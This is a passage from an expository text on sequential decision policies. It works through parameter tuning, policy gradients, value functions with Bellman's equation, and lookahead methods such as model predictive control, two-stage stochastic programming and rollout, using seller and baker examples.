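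The replay assumption may do little harm for small traders. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), which tests a strategy on recorded futures trades, treats the assumption as mild when the strategy accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%.

### Tuning in the field

Live trials need no model, because the real system supplies the information and reacts to the decisions. But they are slow, since "it takes a week to simulate a week" (*Policies*), and a bad parameter loses real money until the operator discovers the problem. The operator also can't control the conditions. A baker who tries forty loaves in June and fifty in July can't easily separate the effect of the change from the effect of the month.

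Many settings have no simulator that people trust. Powell and Ghadimi consider tuning in the field an important research challenge, partly because it would let a policy adapt as conditions change.

### Searching for good parameters

The simplest method is a grid search, which simulates several values of $\theta$ and keeps the best. For the seller, a threshold of 0.5 averages 0.6875, 0.6 averages 0.692 and 0.7 averages 0.6785, so the search keeps 0.6. A finer grid would come closer to the best threshold, 0.577.

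The simulated averages are noisy, though. The price from a single sale has a standard deviation of roughly 0.23, while the thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 differ by only 0.0045 on average. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the seller needs about 21,000 simulated sales with each threshold. Using the same random offers for both reduces this to about 2,500, because the two rules then give different results only when an offer falls between 0.5 and 0.6. A seller testing on real sales can't replay the same offers, and at one sale a day would need more than fifty years for each threshold. Choosing the worse threshold here would lose the seller little, but larger problems have the same noise, and mistakes matter more in them.

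A numerical derivative uses pairs of runs to find out which way to move. One simulates the policy at $\theta + c$ and $\theta - c$, for a small number $c$, and calculates

$$g = \frac{\bar F(\theta + c) - \bar F(\theta - c)}{2c}.$$

Then one changes $\theta$ to $\theta + a g$, where $a$ is the step size, and repeats. Starting from $\theta = 0.5$, with $c = 0.05$ and enough runs to remove the noise, the seller gets $g \approx 0.124$. With $a = 0.5$, the threshold moves to 0.562, and the next step takes it to 0.574.

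With several parameters, one can shift them one at a time, which takes a pair of runs for each. *Simultaneous perturbation*, the method that Powell and Ghadimi adapted to tune an energy-storage policy, shifts them all at once. It picks a random direction $\Delta_i = \pm 1$ for each parameter and estimates every derivative from the same pair:

$$g_i = \frac{\hat F(\theta + c\Delta) - \hat F(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

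Each $g_i$ also picks up the effects of the other shifts, but these average out over many random directions. Any method that climbs in small steps can get stuck because the average reward may have several peaks, so people often run it from several starting points.

### The policy gradient

The policy gradient estimates the derivative without shifting $\theta$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces its central identity to Williams (1992). The method requires a randomised policy, so let $\pi_\theta(x \mid S)$ be the probability of choosing decision $x$ in state $S$.

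A trajectory is a complete run, $\tau = (S_0, x_0, S_1, x_1, \dots, S_T, x_T)$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of everything that happens in it:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(S_0)\ \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(x_t \mid S_t)\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, x_t).$$

Here $P$ stands for the transition probabilities, which combine the transition function with the distribution of $W$. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run, the objective is $F(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, and its derivative is $\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$.

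This isn't yet an average that one can estimate by sampling. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$. Substituting this in gives

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(S_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid S_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, x_t).$$

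Only the middle sum contains $\theta$. The weather doesn't change when one adjusts a parameter of the policy, except through the decisions, which are already part of the trajectory. The other terms therefore have a derivative of zero, and

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid S_t)\right].$$

To use the formula, one runs the policy many times, records the decisions and total reward of each run, and averages the expression in brackets over the runs. Decisions from high-reward runs become more likely than decisions from low-reward runs.

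The transition probabilities no longer appear in the calculation, but they still determine which runs occur. The method therefore needs samples from the real system or a simulator, and any error in the simulator can affect $\theta$. The samples must also come from the current policy, because the average is over that policy's runs. Each change in $\theta$ requires new runs, and the basic formula can't use decisions recorded under another policy.

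The policy has to randomise because the formula compares decisions the policy might have made. The seller's fixed threshold accepts an offer of 0.6 with probability 1 whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.51, so the derivative of that probability is zero. A randomised version might accept an offer $w$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-10(w-\theta)})$. With $\theta = 0.5$, it accepts an offer of 0.6 about 73% of the time and one of 0.8 about 95% of the time.

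Suppose this seller refuses 0.6 and then accepts 0.8. Refusing contributes $10 \times 0.731 = 7.31$ to the sum, because a higher threshold would make refusal more likely. Accepting contributes $-10 \times 0.047 = -0.47$. Multiplying the total by the reward of 0.8 gives a derivative estimate of about 5.5. The true derivative is about 0.11, and single estimates have a standard deviation of about 2, so the seller needs around 1,500 runs to be fairly sure of the sign. About 330 pairs of runs are enough if both runs in each pair use the same offers. Randomising also lowers the average reward to 0.664, from 0.6875 with the fixed threshold. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but a live seller would lose money.

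If the transition function is known, one can often avoid the randomising. Madeka and colleagues differentiated the total reward directly through the stock equations, using recorded demand. Suppose the baker's loaves go stale overnight, cost \$1 to make and sell for \$3. One more loaf would have earned \$2 on each day when demand exceeded the target and lost \$1 on every other day. The average of these numbers over the record is the derivative of average daily profit with respect to the target. It is zero when demand exceeds the target on one day in three, so tuning finds that level without the baker writing down a distribution of demand. In their tests at Amazon, this method beat learning methods that didn't use the stock equations.

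### The price of more parameters

With ten values for each parameter, a grid has 10 settings for one parameter, 100 for two and a million for six. Each setting needs its own runs, often thousands. Shifting parameters one at a time takes far fewer runs, since the number per step grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Simultaneous perturbation needs only two runs per step, but its estimates get noisier as parameters are added, so it usually needs more steps or more averaging. The policy gradient gets an estimate for every parameter from one run, which is why people can use it for neural networks with millions of parameters. Its noise tends to grow with the number of decisions in a run, because the formula multiplies the derivative for each decision by the total reward, including rewards the decision didn't affect.

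The amount of history needed grows much more slowly than the number of settings, because one can replay the same history for all of them. Madeka and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the replayed average is within

$$(R^{\max} - R^{\min})\, T \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2M}}$$

of the true average for all $K$ settings at once. Here $M$ is the number of independent products with complete histories, and $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in a period. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from one parameter to six on the grid above multiplies the settings by 100,000, but only about three times as many products give the same guarantee. The result depends on the assumption that the company's orders don't affect the history. Without it, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to the number of settings.

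Restricting the form of the policy can also help. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (2024) combines learning with classical forms such as order-up-to rules, and gives better guarantees than those for estimating a demand model and then optimising, even when the model has the correct form.

The longer a simulation run takes, the fewer parameters one can tune. If a CFA solves an optimisation problem every simulated hour and each takes a second, simulating one year takes almost two and a half hours. Testing a few dozen settings with a hundred runs each would take about a year on one machine, so such a policy needs few parameters or many machines. A neural network that sets order quantities is practical when a simulated year takes a fraction of a second.

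Even an extra parameter that takes little compute to tune may not help much. A second threshold would increase the seller's grid from ten settings to a hundred and recover only the last 0.4%.

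## What does a value-function policy need to know?

The seller's single threshold of 0.577 was a compromise between two decisions with different best thresholds. We can find the best threshold for each by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

A seller who has refused two offers must take the third, which is worth 1/2 on average. At the second offer, refusing is therefore worth 1/2, and the seller should accept anything higher. Half of all second offers are higher, and these average 3/4. So a seller with two offers still to come can expect

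$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac58.$$

At the first offer, refusing is worth 5/8. The first offer beats that with probability 3/8, and offers that do so average 13/16. The seller's average at the outset is

$$\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac58\cdot\tfrac58 = \tfrac{89}{128} \approx 0.695.$$

The best policy is to accept the first offer if it is above 5/8, accept the second if it is above 1/2, and otherwise take the third.

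The same step works for any number of offers. Katriel writes it as $\mu_n = \tfrac12(1+\mu_{n-1}^2)$, starting from $\mu_0 = 0$, so a fourth offer would raise the average to about 0.742. Each $\mu_n$ is both the average price with $n$ offers to come and the threshold for the offer just before them. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which someone tries to draw the lowest number. Applied to the seller, its result is that with many offers the average price falls short of 1 by about $2/n$, compared with $1/n$ for someone who could see all the offers beforehand.

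### Bellman's equation

The backward calculation is a case of a general method that the mathematician Richard Bellman called dynamic programming. Let $V_t(S_t)$, the value of a state, be the expected total reward from period $t$ onwards for someone who starts in $S_t$ and decides as well as possible. Then

$$V_t(S_t) = \max_{x}\Big( C(S_t, x) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t, x\big]\Big).$$

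For the seller with an offer $w$ in hand, $V_3(w) = w$, $V_2(w) = \max(w, \tfrac12)$ and $V_1(w) = \max(w, \tfrac58)$. The equation rests on the principle of optimality, which Bellman named in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Under this principle, the later decisions of an optimal policy must be the best ones for the state that the first decision led to, whatever that decision was.

A value function summarizes the future in one number per state. The value of starting Thursday with 40 loaves accounts for every later order, sale and shortage, averaged over possible demands. With these numbers, the baker can choose an order by looking only one step ahead. Similarly, a seller expecting a hundred more offers only needs to compare the current offer with a single number, the value of waiting.

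According to *Policies*, people can almost never compute $V$ exactly, so a VFA policy uses an estimate, $\bar V$.

### Three kinds of value

The value estimates can be for the next state, the situation just after the decision, or each pair of state and decision. The type of estimate used determines what a person needs to know when deciding.

With values of the next state, the policy is

$$X(S_t) = \arg\max_x\Big( C(S_t,x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\bar V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t, x\big]\Big).$$

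Making a decision with a value function requires the transition function and the distribution of $W_{t+1}$. A seller with a first offer of 0.6 and the stored function $V_2(w) = \max(w, \tfrac12)$ has to average that function over the possible second offers and compare the result, 5/8, with the first offer. The baker has to average over demand for each possible order. With 20 orders and 20 demands, that takes 400 small calculations an evening, which is easy. A trucking company can't do the same for every possible assignment of a thousand drivers.

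Powell (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, avoids this by splitting the transition in two. The post-decision state $S^x_t$ is the state after the decision but before any new information. For the baker,

$$S^x_t = S_t + x_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ S^x_t - W_{t+1}\}.$$

Only the first half, which the baker knows exactly, matters when choosing an order. *Some simplifying structures* traces the idea to Van Roy and colleagues (1997) and notes that reinforcement learning researchers call these states "afterstates". In tic-tac-toe, the afterstate is the board after one's own move and before the opponent's reply. The policy becomes

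$$X(S_t) = \arg\max_x\big( C(S_t,x) + \bar V^x_t(S^x_t)\big).$$

After refusing the first offer, the seller is in the post-decision state "two offers to come", which is worth 5/8. The seller refuses 0.6 because it is less than 0.625, and does not need to know how the offers are distributed to make this decision. Estimating the value already required averaging over the offers. Because the remaining problem contains no randomness, the trucking company can solve it with ordinary optimisation software if $\bar V^x$ has a suitable form.

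A Q-factor, $Q(s,x)$, is the expected total reward from taking decision $x$ in state $s$ and deciding as well as possible afterwards. The policy is to choose the $x$ with the largest $Q(S_t, x)$. For an offer of 0.6, the seller looks up 0.6 for accepting and 0.625 for refusing, so refuses. The policy needs no transition function, probabilities or formula for the immediate reward. Powell recommends Q-factors when the transition function or the distribution of $W$ is unknown.

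The drawback of Q-factors is that there are many more of them than post-decision values. If the shop holds at most 100 loaves, there are 101 possible post-decision stocks, but 5,151 combinations of stock and order that fit on the shelf. Having 12 loaves and ordering 28 leads to the same stock as having 20 and ordering 20. A baker who uses post-decision values can apply what they learn on one of those evenings to the other, but with a table of Q-factors they have to learn about each separately. A table of Q-factors for all the assignments of a thousand drivers would be too large to build.

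### Where the values come from

Backward calculation requires the most knowledge of the future, namely the explicit probabilities of the fifth grade of access. With 100 possible stock levels, planning the baker's week this way takes $100 \times 20 \times 20 = 40{,}000$ calculations a day, or 280,000 in all. Brute force would have to check $1.6\times10^{18}$ paths. If the baker separately counts the loaves that are one, two, three and four days old, with up to 99 of each, there are 100 million states and 40 billion calculations a day.

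In his lecture slides, Powell (2019) describes a version that takes less computation: it works out the values of a random sample of states and estimates the rest with a statistical model. It still steps backwards, so it still needs to average over new information and search over all decisions.

The other approach is to run forwards and learn from what happens. After each decision, one compares the old estimate $\bar v$ with a new observation $\hat v$ and moves part of the way:

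$$\bar v \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar v + \alpha\,\hat v.$$

Suppose a seller estimates that having two offers left is worth 0.6 and having one left is worth 0.4, and updates these estimates with step size $\alpha = 0.1$. The seller refuses a first offer of 0.55, and the second offer is 0.7. Having two offers left was therefore worth $\max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7$ this time, so the seller raises that estimate from 0.6 to 0.61. To make these updates, the seller needs only real sales or a simulator that runs forward from the start.

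However, the estimates determine which states the seller visits, and so what it can learn. If both estimates start at zero, the seller accepts every first offer, never sees a second, and averages 0.5 forever. If both start at 1, the seller refuses nearly everything at first, and the estimates come down as offers arrive. Powell lists the trap in the first case among the main practical problems and says one needs some way to force visits to neglected states. He also warns that the simplest forward algorithm generally doesn't work in practice.

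Recorded experience can be enough to learn Q-factors. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, takes a recorded state $s$, decision $x$, reward $C$ and next state $s'$, and moves $Q(s,x)$ towards $C + \max_{x'} Q(s',x')$. Any policy may have made the decision, so old records remain usable, unlike in the basic policy gradient. But the records must cover every pair of state and decision that matters.

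The dealer's file can't be used to test a threshold of 0.6 by replay, but with a well-chosen state it can be used to estimate the value of refusing an offer. A table of Q-factors would have no entry for refusing 0.55, because the dealer never did. But the post-decision state "two offers to come" is the same whatever offer the dealer refused. Averaging the third offers in the file gives a value of about 1/2 for having one offer to come. Averaging the larger of 1/2 and each second offer gives about 5/8 for having two to come. With a thousand items on file, both estimates would typically be within 0.02 of the truth, whereas comparing the thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 by their average prices took 21,000 simulated sales for each threshold.

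The method relies on knowing that offers are independent. If a low first offer were a sign of a poor item, the file's second offers would come mostly from poor items, and both values would be too low.

### Stored values go out of date

The value 5/8 is correct only when offers run from 0 to 1. If the market weakens and offers run from 0 to 0.5, a seller using the old post-decision values refuses every first and second offer and averages 0.25, while the best policy would average 0.348.

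A seller who stored next-state values and knows about the new market does better. At the second offer, this seller averages $V_3(w) = w$ over the new range and gets the correct threshold, 0.25. At the first offer, the stored $V_2(w) = \max(w, \tfrac12)$ is out of date, so the seller refuses everything and earns 0.3125 on average. Using a model at decision time corrects the next step, but the stored values for later steps still reflect the old market.

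### What errors in the values can cost

Since the values are nearly always approximate, it matters whether small errors in them can lead to terrible decisions. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit, slightly tightening an earlier result by Bertsekas. They consider problems that go on forever, with finitely many states and decisions, in which a reward one period later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal value in every state, then choosing greedily, meaning by the largest immediate reward plus estimated future value, loses at most

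$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the optimal policy, from any starting state.

To prove the bound, let $L$ be the largest loss in any state, and consider a state where it occurs. The greedy policy picks a worse decision there only if errors in the estimates make that decision look at least as good as the best one. The estimates can understate the future value after the best decision by at most $\varepsilon$ and overstate it after the chosen one by at most $\varepsilon$. Both values lie one period ahead, so the mistake loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. From the next state on, the loss is again at most $L$, discounted by $\gamma$. So $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For Q-factors, the errors affect the comparison without the discount, so the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

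Suppose a shop could earn \$100 a day and $\gamma = 0.95$, so its optimal value is \$2,000. If every value estimate is within \$10, or half a percent, the greedy policy loses at most $2 \times 0.95 \times 10/0.05 = \$380$, or 19%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal value is \$10,000, and the same half-percent accuracy only guarantees that the loss is at most \$9,900, or 99%.

One usually cannot calculate $\varepsilon$, the largest error in the estimates, because that requires the optimal values. One can instead put the estimates into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation and find the largest gap, $\delta$, between the result and the estimates. Singh and Yee show that $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a gap of \$1 means errors of up to \$20 and a loss of up to \$760.

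Actual losses are often much smaller. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) says the bound is quite likely loose. One reason is that only differences between values affect decisions. Adding \$1,000 to every estimate makes $\varepsilon$ enormous but changes no decisions. Errors also tend to change only close decisions, where a mistake loses little. Mastin and Jaillet mention that similar bounds exist for problems with a fixed end and no discounting, such as the seller's. If each of the seller's two thresholds is off by 0.1, the worst-case bound allows a loss of 0.1 per decision, or 0.2 in total. The seller actually loses less than 0.009, because a wrong threshold matters only for offers that fall between it and the right one.

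Singh and Yee add the opposite caution, that a policy with a small loss can still be useless. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it loses only that much from there.

### When approximation works

The bound helps only when the estimates are already good. In Powell's experience, value functions work well mainly when their shape is known in advance and the approximation uses it.

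One useful shape is monotonicity, meaning that the value only rises or only falls as some part of the state increases. Powell's slides give as examples equipment that wears out and customers waiting for a vehicle. If a machine with wear level 6 is found to be worth \$400, then levels 7, 8 and 9 are worth at most \$400, so one observation corrects several estimates. Monotonicity can also make the policy simple, such as replacing the machine once its wear passes some level.

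Concavity, where each extra unit adds less value than the one before, is even more useful. (When minimising costs, the equivalent is convexity.) Suppose a loaf costs \$1 and the baker values having $S$ loaves after ordering at $4S - 0.05S^2$ dollars. One more loaf adds about $4 - 0.1S$ dollars, which falls to \$1 at 30 loaves, so the best order tops the shelf up to 30. The order-up-to rule from earlier therefore follows from the shape of the value function. If the baker instead valued every loaf at \$2.50, making the value function linear, the best order would be as many loaves as the shop could hold. Powell reports that simple linear models can do very badly even on small inventory problems.

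With many products, the value function can be a sum of separate concave curves, one for each product, and optimisation software can then handle hundreds or thousands of products together. Powell credits this kind of structure for the success of value functions in planning very large truck and rail fleets.

In the linear-quadratic problem, the shape of the value function is known exactly. The simplest version has one number for the state, $S_{t+1} = S_t + x_t + W_{t+1}$, and cost $S_t^2 + x_t^2$. If the expected cost from the next period on is $pS^2$ plus a constant, the best decision is $x = -\frac{p}{1+p}S$, and the expected cost from the present period on is also a multiple of $S^2$ plus a constant, with $p$ replaced by $1 + \frac{p}{1+p}$. Working back from the end, $p$ is 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, and this one number per period is enough to find the best decision in every possible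 state.

### Why rolling forecasts are so difficult

The value of the energy stored in a battery depends on the forecast as well as the charge. If a battery is half full at six in the evening and strong wind is due at midnight, the stored energy is worth little, because free wind power will soon refill the battery. It is worth much more if the night will be calm.

A forecast for the next 24 hours adds 24 numbers to the state. Even if each number could only be "high" or "low", there would be about 17 million patterns, and with 100 levels of charge, about 1.7 billion states. Concavity still helps with the charge, since each extra unit of stored energy is worth less than the last. But the value doesn't change in any such simple way when the windy hours move from midnight to three in the morning.

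A neural network could take the forecast as an input without listing the patterns, or one could summarise the forecast in a few numbers, such as the total wind expected before breakfast. Either approach might work if the training simulator also revises its forecasts realistically. But the value estimates have to be accurate enough to rank decisions under forecasts that rarely repeat, and Powell and Ghadimi think value functions are generally limited to problems that are fairly simple or have special structure.

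The alternative is to treat this evening's forecast as fixed. The state is then just the charge, and one can quickly calculate the night's values by working backwards. But the forecast will have changed an hour later, so one has to calculate them again.

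## What does a direct lookahead simulate?

An operator who recalculates the night's values every hour, holding the latest forecast fixed, is using a direct lookahead. *Direct lookahead approximations (DLAs)*, a page on Powell's website, recommends this class for "when all else fails", and says the other approaches usually do fail. A direct lookahead needs only a model of the future that can start from the present state, not a good rule or a good value function.

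### The ideal lookahead

In principle, one could choose the best decision by working out everything that might follow from it:

$$X^*_t(S_t) = \arg\max_{x}\left( C(S_t,x) + \mathbb{E}\left\{ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left\{ \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} C\big(S_{t'}, X^{\pi}(S_{t'})\big) \Big|\, S_{t+1}\right\} \Big|\, S_t, x\right\}\right).$$

The formula is easier to read as a decision tree. The root is the present state, with one branch for each possible decision $x$. Each branch splits once for every value that $W_{t+1}$ might take, and the outer average runs over these splits. Each split leads to a new state. The inner maximum means choosing the best decision at each of these later states, and the inner average runs over the information that arrives after $t+1$.

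Because the inner maximum is inside the outer average, later decisions can depend on $W_{t+1}$ but the present one can't. Friday's decision can use everything that has happened by Friday but nothing later, since $\pi$ is a function of the state.

The seller solves the tree with the same arithmetic as the backward calculation, but only for the offer in hand. If the first offer is 0.6, the "accept" branch ends immediately, while the "refuse" branch splits into all possible second offers and is worth 5/8.

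According to Powell's lecture slides, a policy that solved this formula exactly would need no tunable parameters. But the tree is nearly always too large to solve exactly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, estimates the work as the product of the number of states and the number of decisions, raised to the power of the number of periods. With this kind of growth, the baker faced $1.6\times10^{18}$ paths for a single week.

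### Shrinking the tree

A practical lookahead keeps the structure of the formula and replaces its parts with cheaper ones, which Powell marks with tildes:

$$X^{\text{DLA}}_t(S_t) = \arg\max_{x}\left( C(S_t,x) + \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left\{ \max_{\tilde\pi}\ \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left\{ \sum_{t'=t+1}^{t+H} C\big(\tilde S_{tt'}, \tilde X^{\tilde\pi}(\tilde S_{tt'})\big) \Big|\, \tilde S_{t,t+1}\right\} \Big|\, S_t, x\right\}\right).$$

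**A shorter horizon.** The sum stops after $H$ periods instead of running to the end. This does little harm when the effects of a decision fade quickly. In the one-number linear-quadratic problem, looking one period ahead gives the decision $-0.5S$, two periods gives $-0.6S$ and three gives $-0.615S$, while the best decision with a very long horizon is $-0.618S$. The harm is large for a seller who expects a hundred more offers. Looking one offer ahead, the seller would accept anything above 1/2, although waiting is worth about 0.98. Similarly, a battery plan that stops at midnight sells all the stored energy by then, because energy left over earns nothing in the plan. Adding a value function at the end of the horizon can correct this.

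**Sampled outcomes.** The baker might draw three demands at random at each point in the tree instead of considering all 20 possible values. The week then has about $2.8\times10^{12}$ paths, which is still too many to simulate, but three days have only 216,000. The number of paths no longer depends on how many values demand can take.

Sampling can also distort the values. Suppose the seller draws many second offers and, for each one, estimates the third offer by averaging $m$ draws. Taking the larger of the second offer and this noisy estimate makes waiting look better than it is, because the simulated seller benefits from lucky draws. On average, refusing the first offer appears to be worth $5/8 + 1/(24m)$. The error is small with ten draws, but with one draw the estimate is 2/3 instead of 5/8.

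The version that needs the least computation draws one value for each future period and plans as if those values were certain. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) does this in its experiments and reports that lookahead can still help in practice. The shortcut works badly in the selling problem. For example, a seller who draws 0.9 and 0.3 refuses a real offer of 0.8. The policy averages 0.639, which is worse than planning with the mean.

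**Fewer state variables.** The baker might count loaves without recording their ages. If there are 30 loaves and 12 will be too old to sell tomorrow, the plan for tomorrow includes 12 loaves that can't be sold. Sometimes the lookahead model holds constant a variable that changes in the base model. Powell calls this a latent variable. The most common example is a forecast.

**A simple rule for later decisions.** The inner maximum is often the hardest part because it requires the best decision at every later state, but one can replace it with a fixed rule. For example, the baker might choose tonight's order by assuming that every later order will top the shelf up to forty. Ideally the rule's parameter, here forty, would depend on tomorrow's state, since the best level after a busy Saturday differs from the best level after a quiet one, but Powell suggests using the same value everywhere for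 simplicity. According to his slides, the inner rule may come from any of the four classes, and simplicity matters more than optimality because nobody will carry out the rule's decisions.

Every lookahead needs a stand-in for the later decisions, and the choice of stand-in affects how attractive waiting looks now. The main forms of direct lookahead differ mostly in this choice.

### Deterministic lookahead

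The most common form of direct lookahead replaces the whole uncertain future with one forecast. Control engineers call it model predictive control, and operations researchers often call it a rolling horizon procedure. It works as follows in each period.

1. Observe the present state.
2. Forecast every unknown quantity for the next $H$ periods.
3. Find the best sequence of decisions for that forecast.
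4. Carry out the first decision and discard the rest.

The optimisation in step 3 is

$$\max_{x,\ \tilde x_{t,t+1},\dots,\tilde x_{t,t+H}}\ \left( C(S_t,x) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{t+H} C(\tilde S_{tt'}, \tilde x_{tt'})\right).$$

Without the averages and the inner policy, only a list of decisions remains. Ordinary optimisation software can often handle thousands of these decisions at once. A car's navigation system works this way, finding the shortest route under current estimates of travel times and updating it when the estimates change.

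A direct lookahead that uses a single forecast assumes that all later decisions can be fixed today. Its model includes no new information that could give a reason to change them.

For the seller, both later offers become 1/2. Refusing is then worth 1/2, and the seller accepts a first offer above 1/2. At the second offer the threshold is again 1/2, which is correct. In fact every method in the rest of this section gets the second threshold right, so they differ only in the first. If the first threshold is $a$, the average price is

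$$\frac{1-a^2}{2} + \frac{5a}{8},$$

and with $a = 1/2$ this is 0.6875. The seller sells too readily because the model leaves out the option to refuse a poor second offer.

A more accurate forecast wouldn't help, since 1/2 is the correct mean. Using the full distribution of offers wouldn't help either if the seller must fix the later decisions in advance. The seller could plan to take the second offer or the third, and both plans average 1/2. This is called open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, later decisions can respond to what has happened. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates the difference with a short route that has an obstacle in its left or right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and both look risky. A closed-loop planner can score "enter, then take whichever passage is open".

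*Reinforcement Learning* gives a version with numbers. Going down always earns 20. Going up leads to one of two places with equal probability, where the right next move earns 30 and the wrong one earns nothing. The right move is up in one place and down in the other. Every open-loop plan that starts by going up averages 15, so the open-loop planner goes down and earns 20. A planner that can see which place it has reached before choosing its second move can go up first and always earn 30.

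As a partial remedy, Bertsekas (2024) proposes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* keeping the uncertainty in the next period and using fixed values only after that. He argues that the first step of a lookahead needs precision, while the later steps only estimate what the next state is worth, and that simplifying them often seems to lose little. The baker would solve one deterministic plan for each combination of tonight's order and tomorrow's demand, or 400 plans instead of one. The seller would average the better of the second offer and 1/2, which gives the exact value, 5/8. With four offers the result would no longer be exact, because the first decision would still leave out the option to refuse the third.

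### Two-stage stochastic programming

The two-stage programme keeps the uncertainty but simplifies when one learns about it. Dantzig introduced the idea in 1955, and Powell and Ghadimi say that policies of this kind have since appeared in thousands of publications. The steps are:

1. Draw $N$ scenarios, each a complete sequence of future information for the next $H$ periods.
2. Choose one present decision that all the scenarios share, and a separate full set of later decisions for each scenario.
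3. Carry out the present decision, then draw new scenarios in the next period.

With equally likely scenarios, numbered $\omega = 1,\dots,N$, the problem is

$$\max_{x,\ \tilde x_{tt'}(\omega)}\ \left( C(S_t,x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\omega=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t'=t+1}^{t+H} C\big(\tilde S_{tt'}(\omega), \tilde x_{tt'}(\omega)\big)\right).$$

The present decision $x$ can't depend on the scenario, since it has no index $\omega$. But the later decisions are optimized separately for each scenario with all of it known, so Tuesday's decisions in scenario 17 already take that scenario's Friday into account. The two-stage model therefore assumes that we will learn the entire future immediately after the present decision. It has one path per scenario, whereas a tree that revealed information hour by hour, with ten possible outcomes an hour, would have $10^{24}$ paths for a single day.

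A two-stage programme assumes that the future becomes known right after the first decision, which is harmless when only that decision matters. Suppose a baker's loaves go stale overnight, cost \$1 and sell for \$3, and tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 30 or 50. A deterministic lookahead plans for the average demand and gives an order of 40, which earns \$65 on average. A two-stage programme evaluates each order under both demands and gives an order of 50, which earns \$70 on average, the maximum possible. The baker has nothing left to decide once tomorrow's demand is known, so assuming it is revealed too early doesn't change the best order.

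The seller does have something left to decide. In each scenario, the two-stage model shows both later offers and takes the higher one. The higher of two uniform offers averages 2/3, so the seller accepts a first offer only if it is above 2/3. The average price is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac58 = \tfrac{25}{36} \approx 0.694.$$

This is better than the deterministic lookahead's 0.6875 and only about 0.001 below the best possible. This seller makes the opposite mistake and waits too readily, because it expects to compare two offers that will never be available at the same time.

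In general, if the probabilities are right, fixing all the later decisions in advance can only understate the value of the future, and letting each of them depend on the complete future can only overstate it. The true value, 5/8 for the seller, lies between the two estimates. A plan based on a single average forecast can break this pattern. The baker who plans for exactly 40 customers expects to earn \$80, more than any policy can earn on average.

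Powell and Ghadimi add that the scenarios can't respond to the decisions. A battery operator has to draw the prices before solving the problem, so a standard two-stage programme can't represent any effect of the operator's purchases on the price.

### Rollout

Rollout uses a simple rule, called the base rule, for all the later decisions. It is the "simple rule" shortcut from above in its purest form:

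1. List the decisions available now.
2. For each one, simulate taking it and then following the base rule to the end of the horizon, over many random futures.
3. Carry out the decision with the highest average total.
4. Do the same again in the next period.

Bertsekas credits the name "rollout" to Tesauro's work in the 1990s on a backgammon program, which evaluated a move by simulating many complete games from the resulting position and averaging their results.

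A baker who simulates 100 weeks for each of 20 possible orders simulates 14,000 days every evening, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The simulation can include loaf ages, random deliveries and demand that depends on earlier shortages, because it only has to run forward.

Each rollout simulates the base rule from the next period on, although one will actually do another rollout then. Simulating the base rule still ensures that the rollout policy is never worse than the base rule, if the model is correct and the averages are accurate. In every state, the base rule's own decision is one of the candidates, so the best candidate followed by the base rule is at least as good as the base rule alone. The same is true in the next period, so replacing the base rule's decision there can't hurt either, and the same argument applies in each period up to the last.

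The simple rule "take the next offer" averages 0.5. If the seller starts from that rule, refusing is worth 1/2, so a seller using rollout accepts any offer above 1/2 and averages 0.6875. Starting from the tuned threshold of 0.577 works better. Refusing the first offer and then following the threshold rule is worth 0.622, so the seller accepts a first offer above 0.622 and a second above 1/2. This raises the average from the threshold rule's 0.6925 to within 0.000005 of the best possible.

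Using the rollout policy itself as the base rule would make the assumption more accurate. But every simulated later decision would then need its own rollout, and the baker's 14,000 simulated days would become nearly 200 million. Bertsekas notes that the computation needed to go further quickly becomes overwhelming.

### Tree search

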